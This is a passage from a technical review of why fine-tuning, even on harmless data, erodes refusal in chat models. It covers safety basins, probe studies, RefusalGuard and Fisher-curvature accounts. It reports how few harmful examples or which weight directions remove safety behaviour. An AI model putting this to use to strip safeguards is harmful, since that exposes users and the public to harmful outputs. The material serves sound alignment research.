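The direction of a weight change matters far more for refusal than its size. Random changes that flip hundreds of gates in every layer can leave refusal intact, while fine-tuning changes of roughly similar size can remove it. Inside the fine-tuned models, harmful requests remain easy to tell from harmless ones, but fine-tuning gradually weakens a signal found just before the answer begins.

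### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on either harmful or harmless data can make a model give more harmful answers. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites two of their results. A single pass over Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised one model's share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. In GPT-3.5, training on ten harmful examples raised it from 1.8% to 88.8%.

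Cao and colleagues studied benign fine-tuning on a larger scale. They took eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and trained each with LoRA on five benign datasets, using three random seeds per dataset. Another 18 full fine-tunes of two of the models brought the total to 138 fine-tuned versions.

Fine-tuning on everyday instructions raised harmful compliance the most. In the seven models that are not mixtures of experts, LoRA fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised it by at least ten percentage points in all 21 runs. Dolly, another instruction dataset, had this effect in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had it in only three runs, all with OLMo-2-13B, and the medical exam questions of MedQA never did. Full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets raised harmful compliance more than LoRA did. In Llama-3.1-8B,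 it rose from 0.7% to between 54% and 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 percentage points.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) report an attack success rate of 34% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, while Cao and colleagues measured 0.3% harmful compliance for the same model and dataset. The two papers disagree in the same way on MedQA. Differences in training length or in how answers were judged could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. The safety of task-specific data may therefore depend on the training set-up as well as the data.

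### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, replaced fine-tuning with random noise. They evaluated models with the weights

θ + α d,

where d is a random direction, scaled so that α = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of the length of its weights. In LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, refusal stayed at its original level up to a certain distance and then collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the area of stable refusal a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally as the set of changes along two random directions, within given limits, that keep a harmfulness score below a threshold. Because the definition covers only random directions, a model can be in the middle of a wide basin and still be close to weights that no longer refuse.

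The sudden collapse could come from a gradual change inside the model. Chen and colleagues found that as noise increases, measures based on an answer's probability change smoothly, while measures that count successes and failures stay flat and then drop. A smoothly shrinking refusal margin would have the same effect, because the answer changes only when the margin reaches zero.

Jailbreaks were much more sensitive to noise than ordinary requests. Slightly changed versions of LLaMA2 and Vicuna could resist jailbreak prompts that worked on the original models. An attacker typically adjusts such a prompt until it barely succeeds, so it probably lies close to the decision boundary, where a small weight change can restore refusal. The LLaMA2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

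Random noise also moves region boundaries. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score under noise of 0.001 per weight. If its weights have a typical size of 0.02, this noise shifts pre-activations by about 5% of their spread. In the example layer of 14,336 units, that would flip about 230 gates per token, not counting flips caused by noise in earlier layers.

Moving boundaries and flipping gates is therefore not enough to break refusal. The same noise also changes the affine maps by about 5%, so it is equally strong evidence that a small change to the maps is not enough either. To break refusal through either mechanism, the change must be in a suitable direction.

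### Comparing changes of equal size

Comparing noise with fine-tuning is fair only if both change the weights by the same amount. Peng and colleagues did not match the sizes. They scaled noise to the norm of the weights but plotted fine-tuning in units of the fine-tuning change. Their fine-tuning data also contained harmful examples.

Chen and colleagues did match them, by rescaling every change to the length of the random noise. They tested these directions in Qwen2.5-7B:

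| Direction of the weight change | Effect at equal length |
|---|---|
| Random | No effect on safety at first, then a collapse |
| Further official training on data similar to the original | Much like random noise |
| Alpaca, one pass | Less room before abilities decline, and a sharper decline |
| Ten steps on harmful examples | Safety collapses quickly, other abilities remain |
| Direction chosen to do the most damage | Everything collapses at the smallest distance tested |

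Rescaling shows which directions are dangerous but not how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. The full fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues, which used 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, allow a rough estimate. Their optimizer moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so a typical weight would move by about 0.0003 if its steps had random signs, and by at most 0.004 if they all had the same sign. Qwen2.5-7B withstood noise of 0.001, which is within this range, yet full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 3.1% to between 44% and 53%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models are different and the true distance is unknown.

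The effect of a small weight change on refusal depends heavily on its direction. If g is the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to the weights, a small change Δθ shifts the margin by about g·Δθ. When Δθ points along g, the shift is the product of their lengths. A random Δθ of the same length typically produces a shift smaller by a factor of √P, where P is the number of weights, which is about 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights.

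For the same reason, a wide basin guarantees little about fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues prove that if a model with noisy weights has an average safety score p, then after any weight change Δθ the noisy model's score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where σ is the noise per weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee drops to 50% at a change of length 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250. The theorem does cover every direction, but only for changes tens of thousands of times shorter than the noise.

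Weight changes of equal length can also flip different numbers of gates. LoRA changes have low rank, so they can concentrate their effect on particular inputs. If a rank-one change s u vᵀ to a layer with d inputs has the same total length as random noise, and the layer's input has a cosine similarity of c with v, the change typically shifts the layer's pre-activations √d · c times as far as the noise does. For d = 4,096 and c = 0.1, that is 6.4 times as far, and about 1,400 gates would flip instead of 230. To rule out boundary movement as the cause, an experiment would have to match the number of flipped gates, and preferably which units they belong to.

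The sensitive directions may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtracted base weights from aligned weights and found the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay in those directions. They report that, compared with random parts of equal squared length, this part improved mathematics performance more after useful training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training.

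However, the differences in harmfulness were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 with the strongest three quarters of the directions and about 3.55 with either of two random selections. Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored 1.90 with the strongest three quarters, and 1.83 and 1.92 with the random selections. The stronger finding is that neither useful nor harmful changes were concentrated in the supposed safety directions. Training on harmless data could therefore disturb refusal simply because it changes weights that refusal also depends on.

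### Compression and pruning

Compression usually stores each weight at lower precision. If the rounding errors are unrelated to refusal, they should act much like random noise. For weights between −0.06 and 0.06, rounding to 256 evenly spaced values causes a typical error of 0.00014, well below the noise that Qwen2.5-7B withstood. With 16 values, the typical error is 0.0023, more than twice that noise. Practical methods reduce the error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights. By this estimate, mild compression should preserve most refusals, while extreme compression could damage them along with other abilities.

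Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Removing 1% of weights of typical size changes a matrix by 10% of its length, which is large compared with the noise above. The change can also be far from random, depending on which weights are removed. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) uses pruning to study safety, and Cao and colleagues cite it among the work that traces safety behaviour to particular parts of a model. Ponkshe and colleagues also cite evidence that pruning can weaken safety.

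Such results show that some weights matter for refusal, but they don't show that gate flips cause the loss of refusal during fine-tuning. Pruning an entire ReLU unit has the same effect as forcing its gate off, whatever its activation. Pruning a unit with an activation of 5 therefore removes 5 times its value vector, far more than a gate flip caused by a small weight change would remove.

### Harmful requests remain recognizable

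A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or may still distinguish them but fail to use that distinction when deciding whether to refuse. Cao and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's residual stream as input, to tell these possibilities apart. They trained the probes on each aligned model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the fine-tuned models still represent the distinction in the same way, since a probe retrained on each version could succeed even if the representation had changed.

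They read the residual stream at two places. The request's last token comes after the whole request. Chat software then adds a few fixed tokens, the chat template, to mark the start of the model's turn. At the last of these, the model computes the first token of its answer. At each place, the researchers measured how well the probe's scores separated the two kinds of request:

d' = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation.

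Retention is d' in the fine-tuned model divided by d' in the aligned model, so a retention of 1 means fine-tuning left the separation unchanged. The table gives medians. Refusal counts as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten points.

| Place and probe | Retention, refusal weakened | Retention, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Template's last token, frozen probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
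| Template's last token, probe trained anew | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Template's last token, attention outputs | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Template's last token, MLP outputs | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Template's last token, probe for long requests | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe almost perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 models, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of at least 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, but harmless requests did not move. The gap between the two averages roughly halved where refusal weakened, and the scores became more spread out. The probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

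Versions that lost more separation generally also lost more refusal. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention than every version that kept it. The probe for long requests, which serves as a control, also lost separation, so fine-tuning changes this position in general. But its losses were much less accurate at distinguishing the versions with weakened refusal from the rest.

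The near-perfect result at the request is partly due to the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, median retention where refusal weakened was 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template, a smaller but still clear contrast. The probes detect only what information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal.

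### Threshold, gate flips or changed maps

The drift begins early. The next table shows medians for the 22 LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, with one seed per model and dataset. The second column is calculated from the learning-rate schedule.

| Step | Share of total learning rate applied | Retention at the template | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 points |
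| 25 | 22% | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 45% | 0.46 | 18 points |
| 100 | 81% | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 100% | 0.45 | 22 points |

After 25 steps, about nine tenths of the loss in retention had occurred, but only two fifths of the rise in compliance. Compliance could lag like this if the model complies only when a score is below a threshold, and the score falls gradually. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the scores of harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lowering the average score from 1 to 0.7 raises compliance from almost zero to 2%. Lowering it another 0.3, to 0.4, raises compliance to 31%.

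This threshold is a decision boundary, but not necessarily a boundary between linear regions. In the Alpaca version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of individual harmful requests changed by varying amounts. If a single gate had switched refusal off, the scores would probably have formed two groups, one near the old value and one near a new value. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, a request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. A request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused.

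How borderline a harmful request was before fine-tuning was a poor guide to whether the model would answer it afterwards. The aligned model's probe scores at the template's last token predicted this with a median AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68, depending on the model, while the fine-tuned models' scores for the same requests reached 0.70 to 0.96. Fine-tuning must therefore have moved some requests much further than others. This counts against the idea that a border shifts evenly and reaches the nearest requests first, although the probe measures distance from harmless requests, not from the nearest region boundary.

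Many small gate flips could produce the same gradual drift as a change in the maps. In the attention-only LoRA runs, the MLP outputs lost the most separation even though no MLP weight had changed. The loss must have come from changes in the MLPs' inputs, which acted through the original maps, through flipped gates or through both.

The early timing favours the maps, since the gate term is smallest when the weight change is small. But even in the runs that kept refusal, the residual stream at the template's last token typically moved by 0.84 times the distance between the average harmful and harmless vectors, which is probably enough to flip many gates. These runs are therefore another control, closer to the runs that lost refusal than random noise is. Activations moved in both groups, but those for harmful requests moved far towards the harmless side only in the runs where refusal weakened.

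### RefusalGuard and drift in the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri tracked similar changes and then tried to prevent them. They first found a small set of directions in the aligned model that control refusal, following the work on refusal cones. Let B_0 be the matrix of these directions, B_t the matrix found again after t training steps, h the residual stream vector for a harmful request and Δh the change that training makes to it. They measured three kinds of drift:

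- **Directional drift** is a fall in ‖B_0ᵀh‖, the length of the part of h that lies in the refusal directions, or in the cosine similarity between h and that part.
- **Geometric distortion** is 1 − ‖B_0ᵀB_t‖_* / k, where k is the number of directions and ‖·‖_* is the sum of singular values. It is 0 if the old and new directions span the same subspace and 1 if the subspaces are at right angles.
- **Interference** is ‖B_0B_0ᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖, the share of the change's length that lies in the refusal directions.

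In Llama-3.1-8B, all of them worsened as attack success rose:

| Training step | Cosine similarity | Length in refusal directions | Distortion | Interference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The two measures of directional drift contain almost the same information, because the cosine similarity equals the length of h's projection onto the refusal directions divided by the length of h. The cosine similarity starts at 0.91, which is surprisingly high because it means that 83% of the vector's squared length lies in what appear to be four directions, in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The vectors may have been centred or otherwise processed first. The distortion measure also needs a baseline, since two searches of the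 same model might find different refusal directions.

The final row matches the paper's result for ReFT, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small modules to edit its residual stream. If the whole table describes ReFT, refusal weakened without any change to the key vectors, as in the attention-only LoRA runs.

RefusalGuard adds a penalty to ReFT for edits that lie in the refusal directions:

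loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖B_0B_0ᵀΔh‖².

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut attack success from 41% to 7% but also lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 0.781 to 0.749. After benign training on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 3.5% to 5% of the time with RefusalGuard, compared with 34% to 39% with LoRA, though RefusalGuard was about two points less accurate at mathematics. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten harmful examples, attack success was at most 2% with RefusalGuard and 69% to 75% with LoRA.

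The effect of λ is stronger evidence than a correlation, because limiting movement in the refusal directions preserved refusal. A control that penalizes an equal number of random directions would show whether the refusal directions matter or whether any restriction on the edits would help. Even if the refusal directions do matter, the control would not show whether maps or gates are responsible, since changes to either can move h along those directions.

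### No direct count of gate flips

None of the studies cited here counts gate flips between an aligned chat model and a fine-tuned version that refuses less. The earlier comparison of activation patterns after specialist training did not relate those patterns to refusal.

Cao and colleagues' models would suit such a count. Researchers could record the gates at the template's last token for the same harmful requests in the aligned model, the Alpaca version and the GSM8K version of Llama-3.1-8B. They could then add random noise to the aligned model until it flipped as many gates as Alpaca training did. If the noisy model still refused, the number of flips could not explain the loss of refusal. Researchers would then run the gate-swap test on the flips that occurred consistently in the Alpaca version and rarely in the others.

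## Explanations from curvature in weight space

The main alternative to the partition account attributes fragility to curvature, meaning how steeply a loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. This explanation doesn't require regions or gates. If refusal is very sensitive to a few directions in weight space, a small change along one of them can remove it, and training on harmless data may move the weights along these directions. Measurements support parts of this account, but they conflict on whether safety training makes refusal more or less sensitive, and they cannot rule out a contribution from gate flips.

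### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output distribution responds to small weight changes in each direction. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to request x. The Fisher matrix is

F = E[ ∇log π_θ(y | x) ∇log π_θ(y | x)ᵀ ],

where the gradients are with respect to the weights, the requests x are harmful, and the answers y come from the model itself. The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned model's answers to these requests and the changed model's answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. For a small weight change Δθ,

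safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A step of length α along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the safety loss by about ½λα².

Suppose the toy network refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 57% at (1, 0.6). Its nine weights and constants give nine directions, but for this single input F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 3.26. A step of length 0.1 along that eigenvector raises the safety loss by 0.016 and lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.06, so the network complies even though both gates stay on. A step of the same length the opposite way raises the safety loss by about as much, but the score rises to 0.67. The quadratic formula therefore measures how much refusal changes but doesn't show whether it gets weaker or stronger.

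### How harmless training could reach refusal

Random changes to billions of weights have almost no component along any few given directions, so harmless training with no particular relation to refusal should do almost no damage. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, H the matrix of its second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

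1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards these directions as training proceeds: ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the weights move by

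θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the drift into them comes mainly from the second. Weighted by curvature, this drift is at least ½γt² minus smaller terms. The safety loss is half the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8. The paper's corollary also multiplies this by λ, but γ already includes the curvature and the proof has no such factor. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the drift is proportional to t and the safety loss to t².

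The mechanism works with two weights. Suppose weight a improves the new task, weight b affects refusal, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − c·a·b. At a = b = 0, the gradient has no component along b, so training first changes only a. Once a has grown, increasing b also lowers the loss, and b rises as ½ct², where t is training time. If the safety loss is ½λb², it equals λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies b by 4 and the safety loss by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse.

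### Testing the assumptions

The lower bound does not follow from the proof as written. The quadratic formula has an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and therefore to t³. For small t, this error is larger than any multiple of t⁴, so the guaranteed minimum is negative. The fourth power can still be the right rate if g has exactly no first-order effect on refusal, because the KL divergence is never negative, which rules out a t³ term. But the second derivatives of the model's outputs then also contribute at order t⁴, and they could cancel some of the drift.

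Springer and colleagues also assume that the starting model answers harmful requests exactly as its developers intend, but real models do not. In tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 6.2% before fine-tuning. Away from the optimum, the safety loss has a slope, so fine-tuning can raise or lower it in proportion to t, which is a larger effect than t⁴ early in fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in their appendix, but it also fails wherever the slope is not zero.

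Real failures don't resemble fourth-power growth during training either. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, the cumulative learning rate roughly doubled between steps 25 and 50, and the rise in harmful compliance also doubled, from 9 to 18 points. Fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by about 17. The comparison is rough because compliance is not a KL divergence, and because the fourth-power result applies to early training, which may already be over by step 25.

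The proof also requires outputs that are three times differentiable with respect to the weights. Models with smooth activations generally meet this requirement, but a ReLU network fails it at its region boundaries. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) shows that the gates also divide weight space into cells, one for each combination of gate states across the training examples. The loss is smooth inside a cell and can have a kink at its border. When the toy network's weights cross the border where h2 turns off at (1, 0.6), a region boundary moves across that point in input space, because both crossings are the same gate flip.

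*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves that, for almost all weights, a ReLU network is smooth in its weights at almost every input. But the region of weight space where it stays smooth can be tiny. In a large layer, even small weight changes switch many ReLUs on or off, so fine-tuning leaves the smooth region where it started almost immediately.

Laurent and von Brecht prove that a ReLU network trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a sufficient margin, has only two kinds of local minimum. One lies in or beside a cell where the loss is constant, and the other lies at a kink. Neither is the smooth bowl that the curvature account assumes. Language models use a different loss, so the result doesn't refute the curvature account, but it shows that this assumption can fail for ReLU networks.

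### What Springer and colleagues measured

Springer and colleagues estimated F from the gradients of 100 safe answers, after randomly projecting each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix, as the low-rank condition requires. However, 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so most of the 4,096 directions would look flat even if F were not low-rank, and only the steep fall within the first 100 is evidence for the condition.

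They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, LLaMA-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
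| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA did not increase it. For each run, the researchers computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight change written as a vector. This score is twice the predicted safety loss. With full fine-tuning, the dangerous datasets generally had higher scores than the benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear.

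This supports the quadratic formula more than the explanation of how training reaches the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling γ, which they thought would take too much computation. The overlap score also grows with the square of the weight change's length, so some datasets may have scored higher only because training on them moved the weights further.

### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

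Guo and colleagues tracked curvature through safety training and benign fine-tuning. They estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers. As a control, they used 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset with their correct answers.

In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science questions, so sensitivity was more concentrated in a few directions for safety. The target answers could account for some of this difference, because refusals resemble each other and probably have similar gradients, while correct answers to science questions vary.

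Additional safety training on 10,000 examples lowered the largest safety eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. The researchers then fine-tuned the safer model on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that holds the MLP value vectors, the largest safety eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold. It rose only 1.2-fold in the equivalent experiment with science questions. In the middle layers, safety curvature continued to fall.

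These numbers partly depend on how likely the model already is to produce the target refusals. Guo and colleagues took gradients for fixed refusals, not for answers sampled from the model. If a model refuses with probability p, as in the toy network, such a gradient is proportional to 1 − p, and the eigenvalue to (1 − p)². Raising p from 90% to 99% lowers the eigenvalue 100-fold, even if the score responds to the weights as before. An 11.2-fold rise only requires 1 − p to grow from 1% to 3.3%. But this factor is the same in every layer, so it cannot explain why curvature rose in the last layer and fell in the middle ones.

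Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success from 0% to as much as 85.7% in a Llama model that had received extra safety training on 256 examples. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, also fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. In one comparison, attack success was still 54.2% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Direct gradient conflict therefore makes the damage worse but does not seem necessary for it, as curvature coupling predicts. This does not prove coupling, because even the least conflicting Alpaca examples may conflict somewhat.

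To locate the change, Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream vector at the first answer position with the aligned model's vector for the same request. Doing this after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. A high figure is expected here, because only a normalization step and the vocabulary matrix come after that point, so copying the vector copies nearly everything that determines the first token. Replacements after earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it implies that the later fine-tuned layers also push the vector towards compliance.

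Training on ten safety examples was enough to restore refusal after the 100-example runs, bringing attack success back to 0%. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Like the frozen-probe results, this suggests that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but no longer use that information to refuse.

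### Sharp or flat, last layer or middle

Springer and colleagues attribute fragility to sharp curvature around the aligned model, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduces this curvature. They can both be right about the shape of the curvature, because a few directions can dominate even if every eigenvalue is small. But if the eigenvalues are 100 times smaller, a weight change has to be ten times larger to reduce safety by the same amount. Yet the flattened model reached an attack success rate of 59.6% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 75.4% for the baseline. Curvature at the starting weights was therefore a poor guide to fragility, at least as the researchers measured it.

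A third measurement appears to show that fine-tuning hardly changes the curvature of the loss on harmful content. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions and computed this loss at 400 points, before and after fine-tuning. They then compared the curvature at matching points. It differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

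The difference is one minus the absolute correlation between the two sets of curvatures, so it ignores their overall size. If fine-tuning made every curvature 11 times larger, the difference would be 0%. The result is therefore compatible with the re-sharpening that Guo and colleagues observed. The result also concerns the model's loss on harmful text, not on refusals.

The sources also disagree about which part of the model matters most. Guo and colleagues emphasize the last layer, but Zong and colleagues report that copying weights from safety-trained models had the largest effect in layers 8 to 11. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, fine-tuning overlapped most with the sensitive directions of the query and key matrices in attention. Cao and colleagues weakened refusal by training only attention matrices, so refusal can weaken without any change to the last MLP's weights.

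These findings are consistent if fine-tuning disturbs many layers and the effects accumulate towards the output. Curvature shows where a further weight change would matter, but it doesn't identify which earlier change caused the damage. To test this explanation, researchers could measure Fisher information in the attention-only runs. If the last down-projection re-sharpened there too, the cause would be a change in its inputs.

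### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

The curvature account does not require directions that affect only refusal, and Ponkshe and colleagues found none. Besides the projection test from the previous section, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the part of the weight change along the strongest directions of the earlier safety training. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics performance. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness by a similar amount but reduced mathematics performance less.

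They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should have been between original alignment and later harmful training, since both change safety.

This is a problem for initial orthogonality. If refusal and useful tasks depend on the same sensitive directions, harmless training may move the weights along them from the first step, and the safety loss would then grow like t² even without curvature coupling. The evidence is indirect because Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from weight changes instead of Fisher information. Asif and Amiri also found that fine-tuning changes activations along refusal directions, but in that experiment they trained on ten harmful examples.

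In a separate test, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations for 5,000 prompts from each of several datasets. Activations for two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics questions. This is compatible with the near-perfect probes of Cao and colleagues, because two groups of vectors can vary along the same directions and still have different averages. A probe can use that difference in averages to tell the groups apart.

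### Alignment dynamics

Another explanation uses neither Fisher curvature nor regions. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how each training step changes the probability of an aligned answer. The change is the sum of a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the scores of others, the rebound force at a given position is

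−p⁺ Σ (q⁺_i)² + p⁻ Σ (q⁻_i)².

Here p⁺ is the probability that the answer will be aligned, p⁻ is the probability that it won't be, and q⁺_i and q⁻_i are the probabilities of token i within each kind of answer.

Suppose a model refuses with probability 90%, and its compliant answers start with ten equally likely tokens. If every refusal starts with the same token, the rebound force is −0.89. If refusals also start with ten equally likely tokens, it is −0.08. Refusals that all start with the same token should therefore be more fragile. Both forces are multiplied by p⁺p⁻, the product of the compliance and refusal probabilities, which is 0.09 at a refusal rate of 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Refusal can therefore erode slowly at first and then quickly, even without a t⁴ law.

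Huang and colleagues tested this by training base models to answer safely and then reversing that training in a second stage. Models that had learned from a single refusal template lost safety faster than those trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage used only harmless Alpaca data. When the researchers repeated the original safety training in a third stage, models that had trained longer in the first stage recovered faster, although they had matched the models' safety scores beforehand. This suggests that the effects of earlier training are not fully visible in a model's behaviour.

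The experiments match the theory's qualitative predictions but do not measure the two forces. The theory also assumes that the neural tangent kernel keeps roughly the same structure. For a ReLU network, this means gate flips must not greatly change how training on one example affects another.

### Where the curvature and partition accounts differ

Both accounts predict that small weight changes in certain directions can remove refusal, while most random changes of the same size do little. They also predict that a defence will eventually fail if it protects only the directions that were sensitive before fine-tuning, because sensitivity changes during training. Gate flips are one possible reason for this change.

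| Question | Curvature account | Partition account |
|---|---|---|
| Which weight changes are dangerous? | Those along a few directions of high curvature | Those that flip the gates on which refusal depends |
| Which requests fail first? | Those whose refusal margin is small relative to its gradient | Those closest to a relevant region boundary |
| What if the fine-tuned model runs with the aligned model's gates? | It still complies | It refuses again |

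The curvature account has more direct support than the linear-region account, because researchers have measured Fisher information in models that lost refusal but have not counted gate flips in those models. Its general form is hard to refute, because any smooth model has some directions in which refusal is most sensitive. The specific claims about coupling and the fourth power are easier to test, but nobody has tested them directly.

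### Could gate flips cause the curvature changes?

A single Fisher measurement contains no information about what would happen if a gate flipped. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, split the second derivatives of a loss L into two parts:

H = Jᵀ H_z J + Σ_k (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k.

Here z_k are the model's output scores, J contains their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_z contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For the usual language-model loss, the first part equals the Fisher information. This part treats the model as linear in its weights, with the gates fixed at their current settings. The second part contains the effect of switching to another region.

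In a ReLU network, the second part is zero for pairs of weights in the same layer, as long as no gate flips. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives this for networks with one hidden layer and squared error. For pairs of weights in different layers, the second part remains, but it disappears once the network fits its data perfectly.

Fisher measurements from two checkpoints can still differ because of gate flips, since each uses its own gates. The effect depends on the matrix. Let δ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the MLP's output. For a ReLU unit with input x, key k_i and value v_i, the gradients are

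- ReLU(x·k_i) δ for the value vector, and
- (v_i·δ) x for the key vector if the gate is on, and zero if it is off.

When a gate turns on, the value vector's gradient grows gradually from zero, while the key vector's gradient jumps to its full size. Gate flips from small weight changes should therefore alter the curvature of key vectors much more than that of value vectors. The 11.2-fold increase was in a matrix of value vectors, where the partition account would predict the smaller effect.

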